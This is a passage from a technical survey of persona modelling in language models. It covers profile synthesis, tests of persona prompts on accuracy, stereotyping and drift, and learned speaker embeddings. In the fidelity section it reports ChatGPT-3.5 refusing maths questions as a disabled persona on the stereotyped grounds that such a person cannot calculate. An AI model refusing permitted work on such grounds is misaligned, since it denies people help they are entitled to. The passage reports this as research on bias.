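The margins of error are about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. The written persona did not help the larger model, either alone or alongside the examples. It may have helped the smaller model, whose personas were written using a prompt that the larger model had optimised. The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which other models disagreed. Even so, a 70B model fine-tuned on many other users' choices, with no information about the individual, reached 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM.

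PRISM's participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. In a judge model's ratings, the 70B model's personas matched the right person's wishes 56.1% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time. Much of these personas' content, such as a liking for clear and well-organised answers, apparently applies to almost anyone.

The second method, PLUS, does train the model that writes the profile. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A summariser reads the user's past conversations and writes a profile z. A reward model then scores two replies with the profile in view, and both models train to reduce the loss

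−log σ(score of the preferred reply given z − score of the other given z)

This is the InstructGPT reward model's loss with a profile added to the model's input. The loss is 0.13 if the profile leads the model to score the preferred reply 2 points above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it leads the model to score it 1 point below. The summariser is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of this loss as its reward, and training alternates between the two models. Without such training, summaries tend to list what the user has talked about instead of the kind of answer the user likes.

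PLUS predicted choices 11% to 77% more accurately than a reward model that treats all users alike. If these are relative gains, the baseline model was right at most 56% of the time where the gain was 77%. Accuracy that low would be expected on one of the test datasets, where half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, so a model without information about the user can do no better than chance.

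Nam and colleagues found that short profiles worked better than the user's whole history when the topic changed, while in the SynthesizeMe experiment the 70B model did better with examples of past choices than with a persona. One possible reason is that PLUS trains the reward model to use profiles, whereas SynthesizeMe gives them to a model that has not been trained to use them. Training the reward model together with the model that writes the profiles could in principle produce profiles that only that reward model can use. But PLUS profiles also helped GPT-4o, which was not involved in the training. Its replies with the profiles beat its ordinary replies in 72% of comparisons. An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), avoids the risk by rewarding summaries that help a fixed model predict the user's next activity. Another method, BLUE, trains written profiles against an embedding.

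### Checking a synthesised persona

Every sentence in an extracted or predicted persona should follow from something the person wrote. Hu and colleagues had the writing model cite evidence from the posts, and a second model scored each persona for faithfulness and four other qualities. This filter removed about 30% of the personas. Predictive accuracy can't replace this check, because a false statement can predict well. A profile that wrongly calls the woman in London a lawyer might still correctly predict that she likes precise answers. An invented persona has no source text, so the only thing to check is whether its attributes are as common in the whole set of personas as in the real population.

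Two sentences in a persona can contradict each other even when each is well supported, because people move house and change their minds. DeLucia and colleagues' raters judged facts one at a time, so "has sibling sister" and "has no siblings" could both pass. A natural language inference model can check every pair of sentences for contradictions, which takes 10 comparisons for a persona of five sentences and 4,950 for one of a hundred. If two facts conflict because one is out of date, the dates of the original comments show which to keep.

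Removing near-duplicates is not enough to make a set of personas diverse, because personas with different wording can still lead to the same answers. A better check is to put the same questions to all the personas and compare the spread of answers with that of real people. The equivalent test for a single user's profile is to swap in someone else's. If predictions about the original user are just as good, the profile is too generic to be worth using.

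**Privacy.** *Synthia* (2025), which builds personas from posts on the social network Bluesky, removes usernames, web links, email addresses and phone numbers before a model reads the text. A persona may still identify someone through a combination of details, such as a job, a district and an unusual hobby. Anyone releasing personas should first search them for distinctive phrases and rare combinations of facts. DeLucia and colleagues warn that automatic extraction could help someone impersonate a real person. Removing names does little to prevent this if the impersonator already knows who wrote the comments.

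## Testing what a persona prompt changes

An accurate persona description can still have unwanted effects. A model playing a cardiologist may adopt a cardiologist's manner but get more medical questions wrong. If it plays the woman in London, it may turn her into a cliché or stop sounding like her halfway through the conversation. Testing for one of these faults reveals little about the others, so someone choosing a prompt has to check performance, fidelity and persistence separately.

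### Performance

Comparing a model's scores on the same questions with and without a persona tests whether the persona changes performance. Most such tests have used expert personas like "You are a mathematician", which people add in the hope of better answers. The results conflict. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reviews findings on both sides. Kong and colleagues (2024) reported that role-play prompts improved reasoning, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no reliable benefit across 162 roles, and Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) found that role-play could make reasoning worse.

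To find out why, Hu and colleagues tried 12 personas on six models with three kinds of test. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, and another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. The table shows the average scores of five of the models, first without a persona and then with the persona that matched the question.

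| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 → 7.53 | 71.7% → 69.0% | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 → 7.46 | 68.4% → 46.3% | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 → 7.16 | 59.8% → 58.4% | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 → 6.73 | 53.1% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 → 6.73 | 52.6% → 34.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Adding a persona lowered MMLU accuracy in every model, but shorter personas lowered it less. In one comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens and 66.3% with one of about 150. Longer personas worked better for refusals. A detailed "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak prompts by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the minimal version. That set had only 79 prompts, so the larger gain amounts to 14 more refusals. All the test requests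 were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether the persona also made models refuse harmless ones.

On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B improved in five of the eight categories (writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information, and science) and got worse in maths, coding and the humanities. Hu and colleagues conclude that expert personas help with skills from instruction tuning, such as format and tone, but impair recall of knowledge from pretraining. This explains the MMLU and safety results reasonably well, but MT-Bench less well, since Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play. Hu and colleagues also seem to have sorted the categories partly after seeing the results. They count reasoning without examples as a skill from pretraining, but credit the improvement in the reasoning category to better formatting.

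Llama's 22-point drop on MMLU is too large for lost knowledge alone to explain. The "helpful assistant" persona lowered its accuracy on the social sciences from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered its accuracy on miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, and a persona could presumably change those probabilities without affecting what the model knows. A score below chance is a reason to read the raw output before drawing any conclusion about the persona.

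Hu and colleagues also averaged the scores from all 12 personas regardless of the question, which is close to assigning a role at random. Qwen's MT-Bench average was 7.61, compared with 7.53 with matching experts, and Llama's was 7.42, compared with 7.46. Matching the expertise to the question made little difference, at least on average.

Their proposed remedy, PRISM, is meant to keep the gains from persona prompts without the losses. The model writes questions that might suit each persona and answers each question with and without the persona prompt. It then compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona's answer counts as better only if it wins both times. A LoRA adapter (a small set of trained weight changes) is trained to produce the winning answers without the persona text, and a small classifier called a gate switches the adapter on or off for each question. For Qwen, the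 gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of the harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, refusals rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, and the MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76, a small gain for a test of 80 questions.

An early version of PRISM shows how a judge can mislead. Mistral scored its own answers separately, and the answer with the mathematician persona got the higher score in 68 of 100 comparisons. With a stronger judge, the same persona lowered Mistral's maths score from 9.05 to 6.10. Mistral had apparently given high scores to long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong.

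In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in six fields. The model answered under four conditions: no role, a general expert role, a specialist role chosen by embedding similarity, and a specialist role that another model picked from a shortlist. A judge that didn't know the condition marked different qualities of each answer separately, out of 5, rather than combining them in a single score.

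| Role | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Specialist picked by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changed because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity cancelled out. Which effect was larger depended on what the user wanted. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers averaged 4.40 with the specialist role and 4.38 without a role. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation, they averaged 4.32 with the specialist role and 4.44 without one.

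The role prompts asked for specialist framing and professional terminology, so part of the gain in depth comes from the model following those instructions. Answers with specialist roles were also much longer, and judges tend to reward length. The judge scored accuracy without an answer key.

Much of the earlier disagreement probably comes from these differences between tests. An expert persona can look useful when a judge scores advice, useless when all the scores are averaged, and harmful when a program checks multiple-choice answers. The effect also depends on the model. The same kind of persona raised Llama's average score on MT-Bench and lowered Mistral's by more than 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues tested no dense model larger than 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini is an old model, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in current systems.

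### Fidelity

A persona can also lower performance because the model reproduces negative stereotypes about the person. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas that differed in race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested the models on 24 sets of questions about subjects such as maths, law and physics. None of these traits is a reason to get a physics question wrong, so any drop in accuracy means the model portrayed the person inaccurately.

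When prompted to answer as a physically disabled person or a religious person, ChatGPT-3.5 was at least 35% less accurate, in relative terms, than when prompted to answer as "a human". It often refused to answer, saying for example that a physically disabled person couldn't do calculations. Such refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. Yet when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the model answered no, so asking a model about its stereotypes is a poor way to test for them.

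Refusals are easy to find. To look for less obvious effects, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions that the model had answered as both. On college maths, the model was still 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

Their prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. One told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead it to guess what those abilities are. But telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to assume the persona was as competent as any human made little difference. Adding relevant expertise, as in "a physically disabled historian", reduced the gap, but this works only if the operator knows the subject of the questions in advance.

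The newest model in the study, GPT-4-Turbo, showed the effect for 42% of the personas tested, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5. This doesn't establish a trend, because a later release of ChatGPT-3.5 showed it for every persona. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures can't be applied to current ones. Current models can still be tested for the same effect by changing only an irrelevant trait in the persona and checking whether accuracy changes.

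Opinions and judgements have no answer key, so a model's answers have to be compared with those of real people. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) began by asking how much a persona could help at most. They took ten datasets in which people judged texts, for example by rating how toxic a tweet was. They then used regression to find the share of variation in the ratings (R²) explained by facts about the raters, such as age, gender and sometimes attitudes. Across the ten datasets, these facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. In one set of tweets, they explained 4.5%, while differences between the tweets explained about 57%.

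For comparison, similar facts explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. So a description of the woman in London might predict her vote fairly well but be almost no help in predicting which jokes offend her.

Hu and Collier then put the facts about each rater into prompts for six large models. The predictions improved slightly on average, but much of the improvement came from weak models. On the toxicity ratings, Llama-2-70B's average error fell from 1.70 points to 0.91 on a five-point scale, while GPT-4's rose from 0.70 to 0.74. GPT-4 clearly improved on only one of the four datasets, the one about irony.

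A second experiment used 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, chosen because personal facts predicted some answers well and others badly. The best language model captured about 81% of the variation that a simple regression could explain. If the facts explained half the variation in the answers to a question, the model's predictions would explain about 40%. Where the regression explained less than a tenth of the variation, the model often explained none. Anyone planning a simulation can collect some real answers first and run the regression on them. If it explains little, a persona prompt made of the same facts probably won't do better.

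A persona prompt that works for one population may fail for another. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) matched 303 survey respondents in Egypt with 303 in the United States who had the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. GPT-3.5 received a description of each person and answered 30 of the survey's questions. On questions that the two members of a pair had answered differently, it gave the American's answer 39% of the time and the Egyptian's 26%. It gave the Egyptian's answer 23% of the time when asked in English and 29% when asked in Arabic. Two of the three other models also matched the Americans more often. The third, AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Arabic and English text, gave the Egyptian's answer 30% of the time and the American's 28%.

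The remaining fault is caricature, where the model portrays a stereotype instead of a person. Hu and Collier cite work by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) on this tendency, and suggest that models treat a group as if its members were alike. Averages can hide this. Suppose 60% of women who fit a description support a policy, and the model says yes in all 100 runs. Each run gives the most common answer, but the simulated group has none of the real group's disagreement.

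In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found very little disagreement of this kind. They gave seven models personas with high, moderate or low symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), plus a condition with no persona, and had each model fill in a symptom questionnaire 50 times per condition. The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variation in the answers, partly by design, because the descriptions covered the same symptoms as the questionnaire. The researchers reasonably treat this result as a sign of reliability, but it is also a warning for anyone simulating a population, since real people who share a description usually differ a great deal.

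### Persistence

A persona that is accurate at the start can fade, which researchers call persona drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it with probe questions in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Two copies of a chatbot talked for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a fixed question, and used a program to score how well the new answer followed the prompt, for example by the probability that it was in French. In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt over the eight rounds and began to follow its partner's.

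When no program can score the trait, researchers can compare a model's answers with its earlier ones. *SPASM* (2026) describes asking about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again during it. Drift is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two answers, which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction. This measure detects change but doesn't show whether the change is a fault, since a person who has just had good news should give a different answer about their mood.

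Direct questions can also miss drift altogether, because a model can still report its assigned persona while acting less and less like it. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the personas with ADHD chat for 18 turns with a neutral partner. At turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in the questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation, both on a scale from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the high-symptom persona's self-ratings rose by 0.2, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5.

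Five psychologists rated 20 texts from the first experiment, and their ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings. Those texts were single narratives, however. In conversations, the reliability of the ratings between models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

Drift depends heavily on the conversation. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), observer ratings of a high-symptom persona fell by 4.0 points out of 36 in unscripted conversations and by 0.1 in scripted ones. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models and found that personas faded most when the model also had a task to complete. As a persona faded, the model's answers became more like those it gave with no persona.

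The default assistant character can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks it through the model's internal activity and reports that models moved away from it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed stable in coding conversations. A short test on coding questions could easily miss this drift.

The usual explanation is that the prompt's share of the attention (λ in the earlier algebra) shrinks as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues measured this share in Llama 2 7B. In the attention head they plotted, it stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If attention were spread evenly over all the tokens, the share would have declined smoothly with length. They propose that the model's own words stay in the narrow region of vector space that the prompt's tokens occupy, while the other speaker's words add new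 directions that compete with the prompt. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer.

The evidence that declining attention to the prompt causes drift is incomplete. Li and colleagues call it a hypothesis, since they observed only that attention and obedience declined together. Attention alone also can't easily explain the scripted conversations, because the prompt's share of attention shrinks in those too. Perhaps scripted questions keep returning to the persona, while in free conversation the model increasingly continues from its own recent, blander replies. On the Bayesian account, those replies are also evidence about the speaker.

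**Remedies.** Li and colleagues compared three ways to strengthen a fading prompt.

- The simplest is to repeat the system prompt before some of the user's messages. This uses up part of the context window but needs no access to the model's internals.
- Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. If a token has a probability of 0.4 with the prompt and 0.1 without, a strength of 1.5 gives it a weight of 0.1 × (0.4/0.1)^1.5 = 0.8 before rescaling.
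- Split-softmax raises the prompt's share of attention to a power below 1. With a power of 0.8, a share of 10% becomes 16% and a share of 1% becomes 2.5%, so the boost is relatively larger when the prompt has faded more.

Guidance, split-softmax and repeating the prompt all lowered MMLU accuracy as they got stronger, so the researchers compared them at settings with a similar loss. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did best early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt did best late. Split-softmax's success doesn't show what caused the drift, because extra attention to a prompt would probably make the model follow it more closely whatever the cause.

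Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested text-only remedies on four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns, and after every four turns, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. In most conditions, the researchers inserted a message before some of the student's replies, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the ratings had moved too far from those at turn 4. They removed each message after the reply.

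| Inserted message | Timing | Rating at turn 4 | Rating at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder to follow the persona | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder to follow the persona | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about the symptoms that had changed | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

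Current models still drift from their personas. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than inserting a reminder, and waiting for drift before inserting a message had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The effect of each message was brief. With the full persona repeated on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 over intervals with an inserted message and fell by an average of 5.2 over intervals without one.

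The targeted instruction did best by far, but a monitoring model wrote it after seeing the judges' rating for each symptom, and the same judges then scored the result on the same symptoms. An independent measure might therefore show a smaller benefit. The 87% also leaves out the early decline. Without any inserted message, the rating fell by about 20 points, roughly 8 of them between turns 4 and 8, before any remedy could take effect.

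Some of that early fall may have been an improvement. Leins and colleagues measured drift from the model's first few replies rather than from a real student's behaviour. Models overuse a persona when they first receive it, so those replies may have contained too many symptoms. Only ratings of real students' conversations could show how much of the decline was an improvement.

Training can also reduce drift. According to Leins and colleagues, the 2025 work on multi-turn reinforcement learning reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. The PICON agents built on that work rarely contradicted themselves but also rarely gave a real answer, so a persistence test should count evasions as well as contradictions.

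### A test plan

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and wants it to speak as an experienced pharmacist. The company would reject the persona if it lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

1. Run the system as it would be without the persona, and keep the model's default system prompt if it has one. When Hu and colleagues merely deleted Llama's default prompt, MMLU accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. If the persona will replace the default prompt, test an empty prompt too.
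2. Write three versions of the persona that differ in wording and length, and report each result. One of the three wordings that Gupta and colleagues used increased the average drop for the disabled persona from 40% to 53%.
3. Add a placebo role, such as an experienced travel agent, with a description of the same length and tone, to check whether the pharmacist's expertise is what helps.
4. Give every prompt the same questions, at the model's normal settings, and repeat a sample of them to see how often the answers change by chance.
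5. Score correctness against an answer key, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Have a judge rate style without knowing which prompt produced the answer. It should compare answers in pairs, in both orders, and someone should check whether it simply prefers the longer one.
6. Have pharmacists answer some of the questions in their own words, and compare the range of their answers with the model's.
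7. Repeat the tests late in long, unscripted conversations, and have observers rate the persona as well as asking the model about it.

The number of questions depends on the design. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each prompt gets different questions, the number needed per prompt is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

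where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. To tell 70% from 67%, this gives 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.221) / 0.0009, or about 3,760 questions for each prompt.

Giving both prompts the same questions is much more efficient, because only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong carry information. If d is the share of such questions, the number needed is approximately

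n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

The company needs about 1,740 questions if d is 20%, and about 870 if d is 10%. It can roughly estimate d from a pilot run of about a hundred questions.

Repeating questions can partly replace finding new ones. Suppose d is 20%, and four fifths of this comes from random variation between runs. If the model answers every question five times with each prompt, the random part shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the test needs about 630 questions instead of 1,740. But the total number of answers rises from about 3,500 to 6,300, so repeats are worthwhile mainly when questions are scarce. Even with unlimited repeats, the test would need about 350 questions, because the persona's effect differs from question to question.

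Testing three wordings creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the three tests raises the multiplier from 7.85 to about 10.5 and, with d at 20%, the number of questions to about 2,330. The model has to answer each question under five conditions (the baseline, the three wordings and the placebo), for a total of about 11,650 answers.

The company should also look at the margin of error, because a test can miss a real drop. With 2,330 questions, the margin for a single comparison is about 1.8 points either way. If accuracy falls by 0.5 points in the test, the true change probably lies between a fall of 2.3 and a rise of 1.3, which rules out a three-point drop. If it falls by 2 points, the true fall could be as large as 3.8, so the company would need more questions to rule out a three-point drop.

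Changes in style are far easier to detect than small changes in accuracy. About 54 answers per prompt would be enough to detect the gain in depth that Xiao and colleagues found. A team that tries a persona on fifty questions will therefore probably notice that the answers sound more expert, but will almost certainly miss an increase of three wrong answers per hundred.

When testing persistence, the sample size is the number of conversations, because ratings within one conversation aren't independent. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, ratings at turn 28 typically varied by about 8 points between conversations. Detecting a 5-point difference between two prompts would require 2 × 7.85 × 8² / 5², or about 40 conversations per prompt.

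## Learning an embedding for each speaker

A written persona works only if a person or a program can describe the speaker in words. The Speaker Model, which Li and colleagues built in 2016, doesn't need a description. Each person in the training data has a vector, which is adjusted during training to help predict what that person writes.

### The Speaker Model

The model has two recurrent networks, one that reads the incoming message and one that writes the reply.

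1. Before training, every speaker gets a vector of random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. In the Twitter experiment, each vector had 1,000 numbers.
2. The first network compresses the message into a single state, from which the second network starts.
3. At every word of the reply, the second network combines its previous output, the embedding of the latest word and the speaker's vector.
4. From the result, it predicts the next word.
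5. The training program uses the prediction errors to adjust this speaker's vector along with the network's weights and the word embeddings.

The network combines the three vectors in step 3 through gates. If h is the previous output, e the word embedding and v the speaker's vector, then

i, f, o = σ(A·h + B·e + C·v) and l = tanh(A·h + B·e + C·v)

new memory = f × old memory + i × l

new output = o × tanh(new memory)

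Each of i, f, o and l has its own learned matrices A, B and C. Since σ gives values between 0 and 1, f is the share of the old memory to keep, i is the share of the new content l to add, and o is the share of the memory to pass on.

Suppose one memory cell makes British place names more probable, and A·h + B·e equals −1 for its input gate i. Without a speaker vector, the gate's value is σ(−1) = 0.27. If a British speaker's vector adds 3, the value rises to σ(2) = 0.88, and the cell takes in about three times as much of its new input.

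People also talk differently to different listeners. In the sitcom *Friends*, Ross doesn't speak to his sister Monica as he does to his on-and-off girlfriend Rachel. For such cases, Li and colleagues designed a Speaker-Addressee Model, which replaces v in the gates with

V = tanh(W₁·v(speaker) + W₂·v(addressee))

The two learned matrices W₁ and W₂ let a person's vector have one effect when they speak and another when someone speaks to them.

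### Results on Twitter and television scripts

Li and colleagues trained the Speaker Model on 24.7 million exchanges from 74,003 Twitter users. Training took about a month on one graphics card. The test conversations came from the same users in the following months, so every speaker in the test already had a vector.

The Twitter data identified only the person replying, so the researchers tested the Speaker-Addressee Model on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The scripts contained 69,565 turns by 13 main characters, too few to train on alone, so the researchers started from a network already trained on roughly 60 to 70 million lines of film subtitles.

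| Data and measure | No speaker vector | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92% | 1.12% | – |
| Twitter, BLEU after reranking | 1.41% | 1.66% | – |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| Television, BLEU after reranking | 1.70% | 1.90% | 1.88% |

BLEU is low for every model because most reasonable replies share few words with the one actual reply. Reranking favours candidate replies from which another network can predict the original message, so it penalises answers like "I don't know" that would fit any message.

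Adding the addressee made no clear difference to the scores, perhaps because the scripts were too short to show how each pair of characters talks. It did affect some replies. When Emily asked "Do you love me?", the model replied "Of course, I love you, Emily."

Li and colleagues had judges compare the Speaker Model with the network without vectors on 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in. Each pair went to 20 randomly chosen speakers. Excluding ties, the judges rated the Speaker Model more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Clear wins were much rarer, at 6.1% for the Speaker Model and 1.6% for the other network. With at most 480 comparisons, the margin of error on the 56.7% is at least 4 points, so the advantage is probably real but small.

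Li and colleagues print the answers of two speakers. One consistently claimed to be from England, live in London, study business and be 18, however the question was worded. The other claimed to come from Indonesia and live in Jakarta, but answered "England, you?" when asked "Where are you from?" This speaker also claimed to study both business and psychology, and gave conflicting ages. The network without vectors had given the same answer to "Where are you from?", so in this case the consensus response apparently outweighed the speaker's vector.

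The judges assessed only whether the answers agreed with one another, and could not tell whether the real Twitter user lived in Jakarta.

### How similar speakers share answers

The model uses the same network weights for every speaker, so people who write alike end up with similar vectors, and the model answers questions similarly as each of them. Li and colleagues give the example of two speakers who sound British. In the training data, one was asked "Where do you live?" and said "in the UK", while the other was never asked. Because their vectors are close, the model can also give a suitable answer as the second speaker.

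This requires many speakers. Suppose 1% of users write much like the woman in London, and 2% of users have said where they live. Among 74,003 users, about 740 write like her, and about 15 of those have said where they live. Among 1,000 users, only 10 write like her, and there is an 82% chance that none of them has said where they live.

An answer inferred from similar speakers is still a guess. If most of those 15 people live in Manchester, the model's answer for her will probably be Manchester too. The method in effect replaces the consensus of all speakers with the consensus of similar ones, which should work better for a country such as "England" than for a city such as "London". When the researchers had the model answer questions as ten randomly chosen speakers, five of the speakers were given England or an English city as their home, and three were given "spag bol" as their dinner.

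### Storage and limitations

The 74,003 speaker vectors, each with 1,000 numbers, contain about 74 million parameters, more than the roughly 64 million weights in the recurrent layers of the network without speaker vectors. At four bytes per number, they take up 296 megabytes. But each vector takes up only 4 kilobytes, and the model needs only one person's vector to write a reply.

The most serious limitation is that someone who wasn't in the training data has no vector. An operator could use the average of all the vectors, but this would probably bring back the consensus responses. The operator could instead freeze the network and train a new vector on the person's messages, but this requires enough messages and access to the model's weights.

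Nobody can read or edit a vector, so if a speaker moves from London to Leeds, the operator has to retrain the vector on newer messages, which may not mention Leeds.

A speaker's vector is also tied to its model, because it affects the output only through the matrices trained with it. Replacing the model normally means learning every vector again.

### Computing an embedding from a person's history

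An encoder like the one Zhou and colleagues used can also compute an embedding from a person's whole history, so a newcomer with a history can have one without further training. In *Learning Personas from Dialogue with Attentive Memory Networks*, Chu, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2018) trained an early example on quotations from film characters. They trained it to predict which of 72 stock types, such as the lovable rogue, a character belonged to, and used an intermediate vector as the persona embedding. The training task affects what the embedding records. An embedding trained only to distinguish character types, for example, needn't record where a person lives.

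*One Chatbot Per Person* (Ma, Dou and colleagues, 2021) compares the Speaker Model with DHAP, which uses an encoder to compute one vector from all of a person's past replies and another that gives more weight to replies to messages like the current one. DHAP can also copy words the person has used before. On data from 300,000 users of the Chinese social network Weibo, DHAP had a BLEU-1 of 9.3, compared with 5.0 for the Speaker Model. Human judges found that 56% of DHAP's replies reflected the user's history, compared with 25% of the Speaker Model's and 84% of the users' real replies.

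DHAP still scored 8.3 without copying, so copying wasn't the main reason for this advantage. But the data suited an encoder better. These users averaged about 29 exchanges each, less than half the minimum Li and colleagues had required, so the Speaker Model had little to learn each vector from.

Later encoders mostly represent the model's user. In *User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each user's history is a list of events, such as films the user has watched and rated. A small transformer first learns to predict the next event in the list. The researchers then connect it to a language model through cross-attention, in which the text supplies the queries and the user's history supplies the keys and values. For comparison, they also fine-tune the same language model to read the history as text.

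| Task | History as text | History as embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Next film (recall@5) | 0.140 | 0.154 |
| Favourite film genre (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Next place reviewed on Google (recall@5) | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| Favourite category of place on Google (accuracy) | 0.741 | 0.862 |
| Writing the user's next Amazon review (ROUGE) | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Recall@5 is the share of cases where the true item was among the model's top five guesses, and ROUGE measures overlap with the real review. On the favourite-category task, freezing the language model and training only the other parts lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.844.

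For 200 events, the text took up 2,500 tokens and the embeddings took up 32. Ning and colleagues report a 78-fold reduction in computation, which is the ratio of these two numbers. They leave out the encoder's computation, which they consider negligible because the encoder is much smaller than the language model.

Results from a similar system suggest that the gain can come from fitting in more history rather than from the embeddings themselves. Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues (2024), in *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting*, turned each film in a user's history into one vector and had a language model predict which genres the user liked. The table shows F1, which combines the share of predicted genres that were right with the share of right genres that the model found.

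| Input | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 films as text | 0.273 | 0.261 |
| 5 films as embeddings | 0.252 | 0.215 |
| 50 films as embeddings | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| 100 films as embeddings | 0.404 | 0.444 |
| 50 films as text, in a model built for long inputs | 0.529 | 0.557 |

With equally long histories, text did better than embeddings in both comparisons, though the models also differed in the 50-film comparison. But a 50-film history took nearly 16,000 tokens as text, and the model that could read it needed larger hardware and four times the training time. Long inputs have become routine since 2024, which weakens this argument for embeddings, although reading a long history for every request still costs money.

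Using more of a user's history doesn't always improve an embedding. In *MoF* (2026), embeddings built from about the 128 most recent interactions gave the best predictions of users' product ratings.

A system can also combine a stored vector for each user with a computed one. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store about 32,000 numbers per user, compared with 4.2 million for a personal LoRA adapter. A shared network produces the computed vector from the user's history and the current question. On a film-tagging task, accuracy was 59.5% without personalisation, 65.7% with only the computed vector and 75.1% with both. A new user with some history could therefore get roughly 40% of the accuracy gain immediately, and the rest after the operator has trained a stored vector. A new user with no history gets only the general model.

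Even a very short history may be enough to start with. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a system that combines patterns learned from other users with a tiny code for the new user. With one past record from the new user, it sorted news articles with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a personal adapter trained on the same record.

### Refining an encoder's first guess

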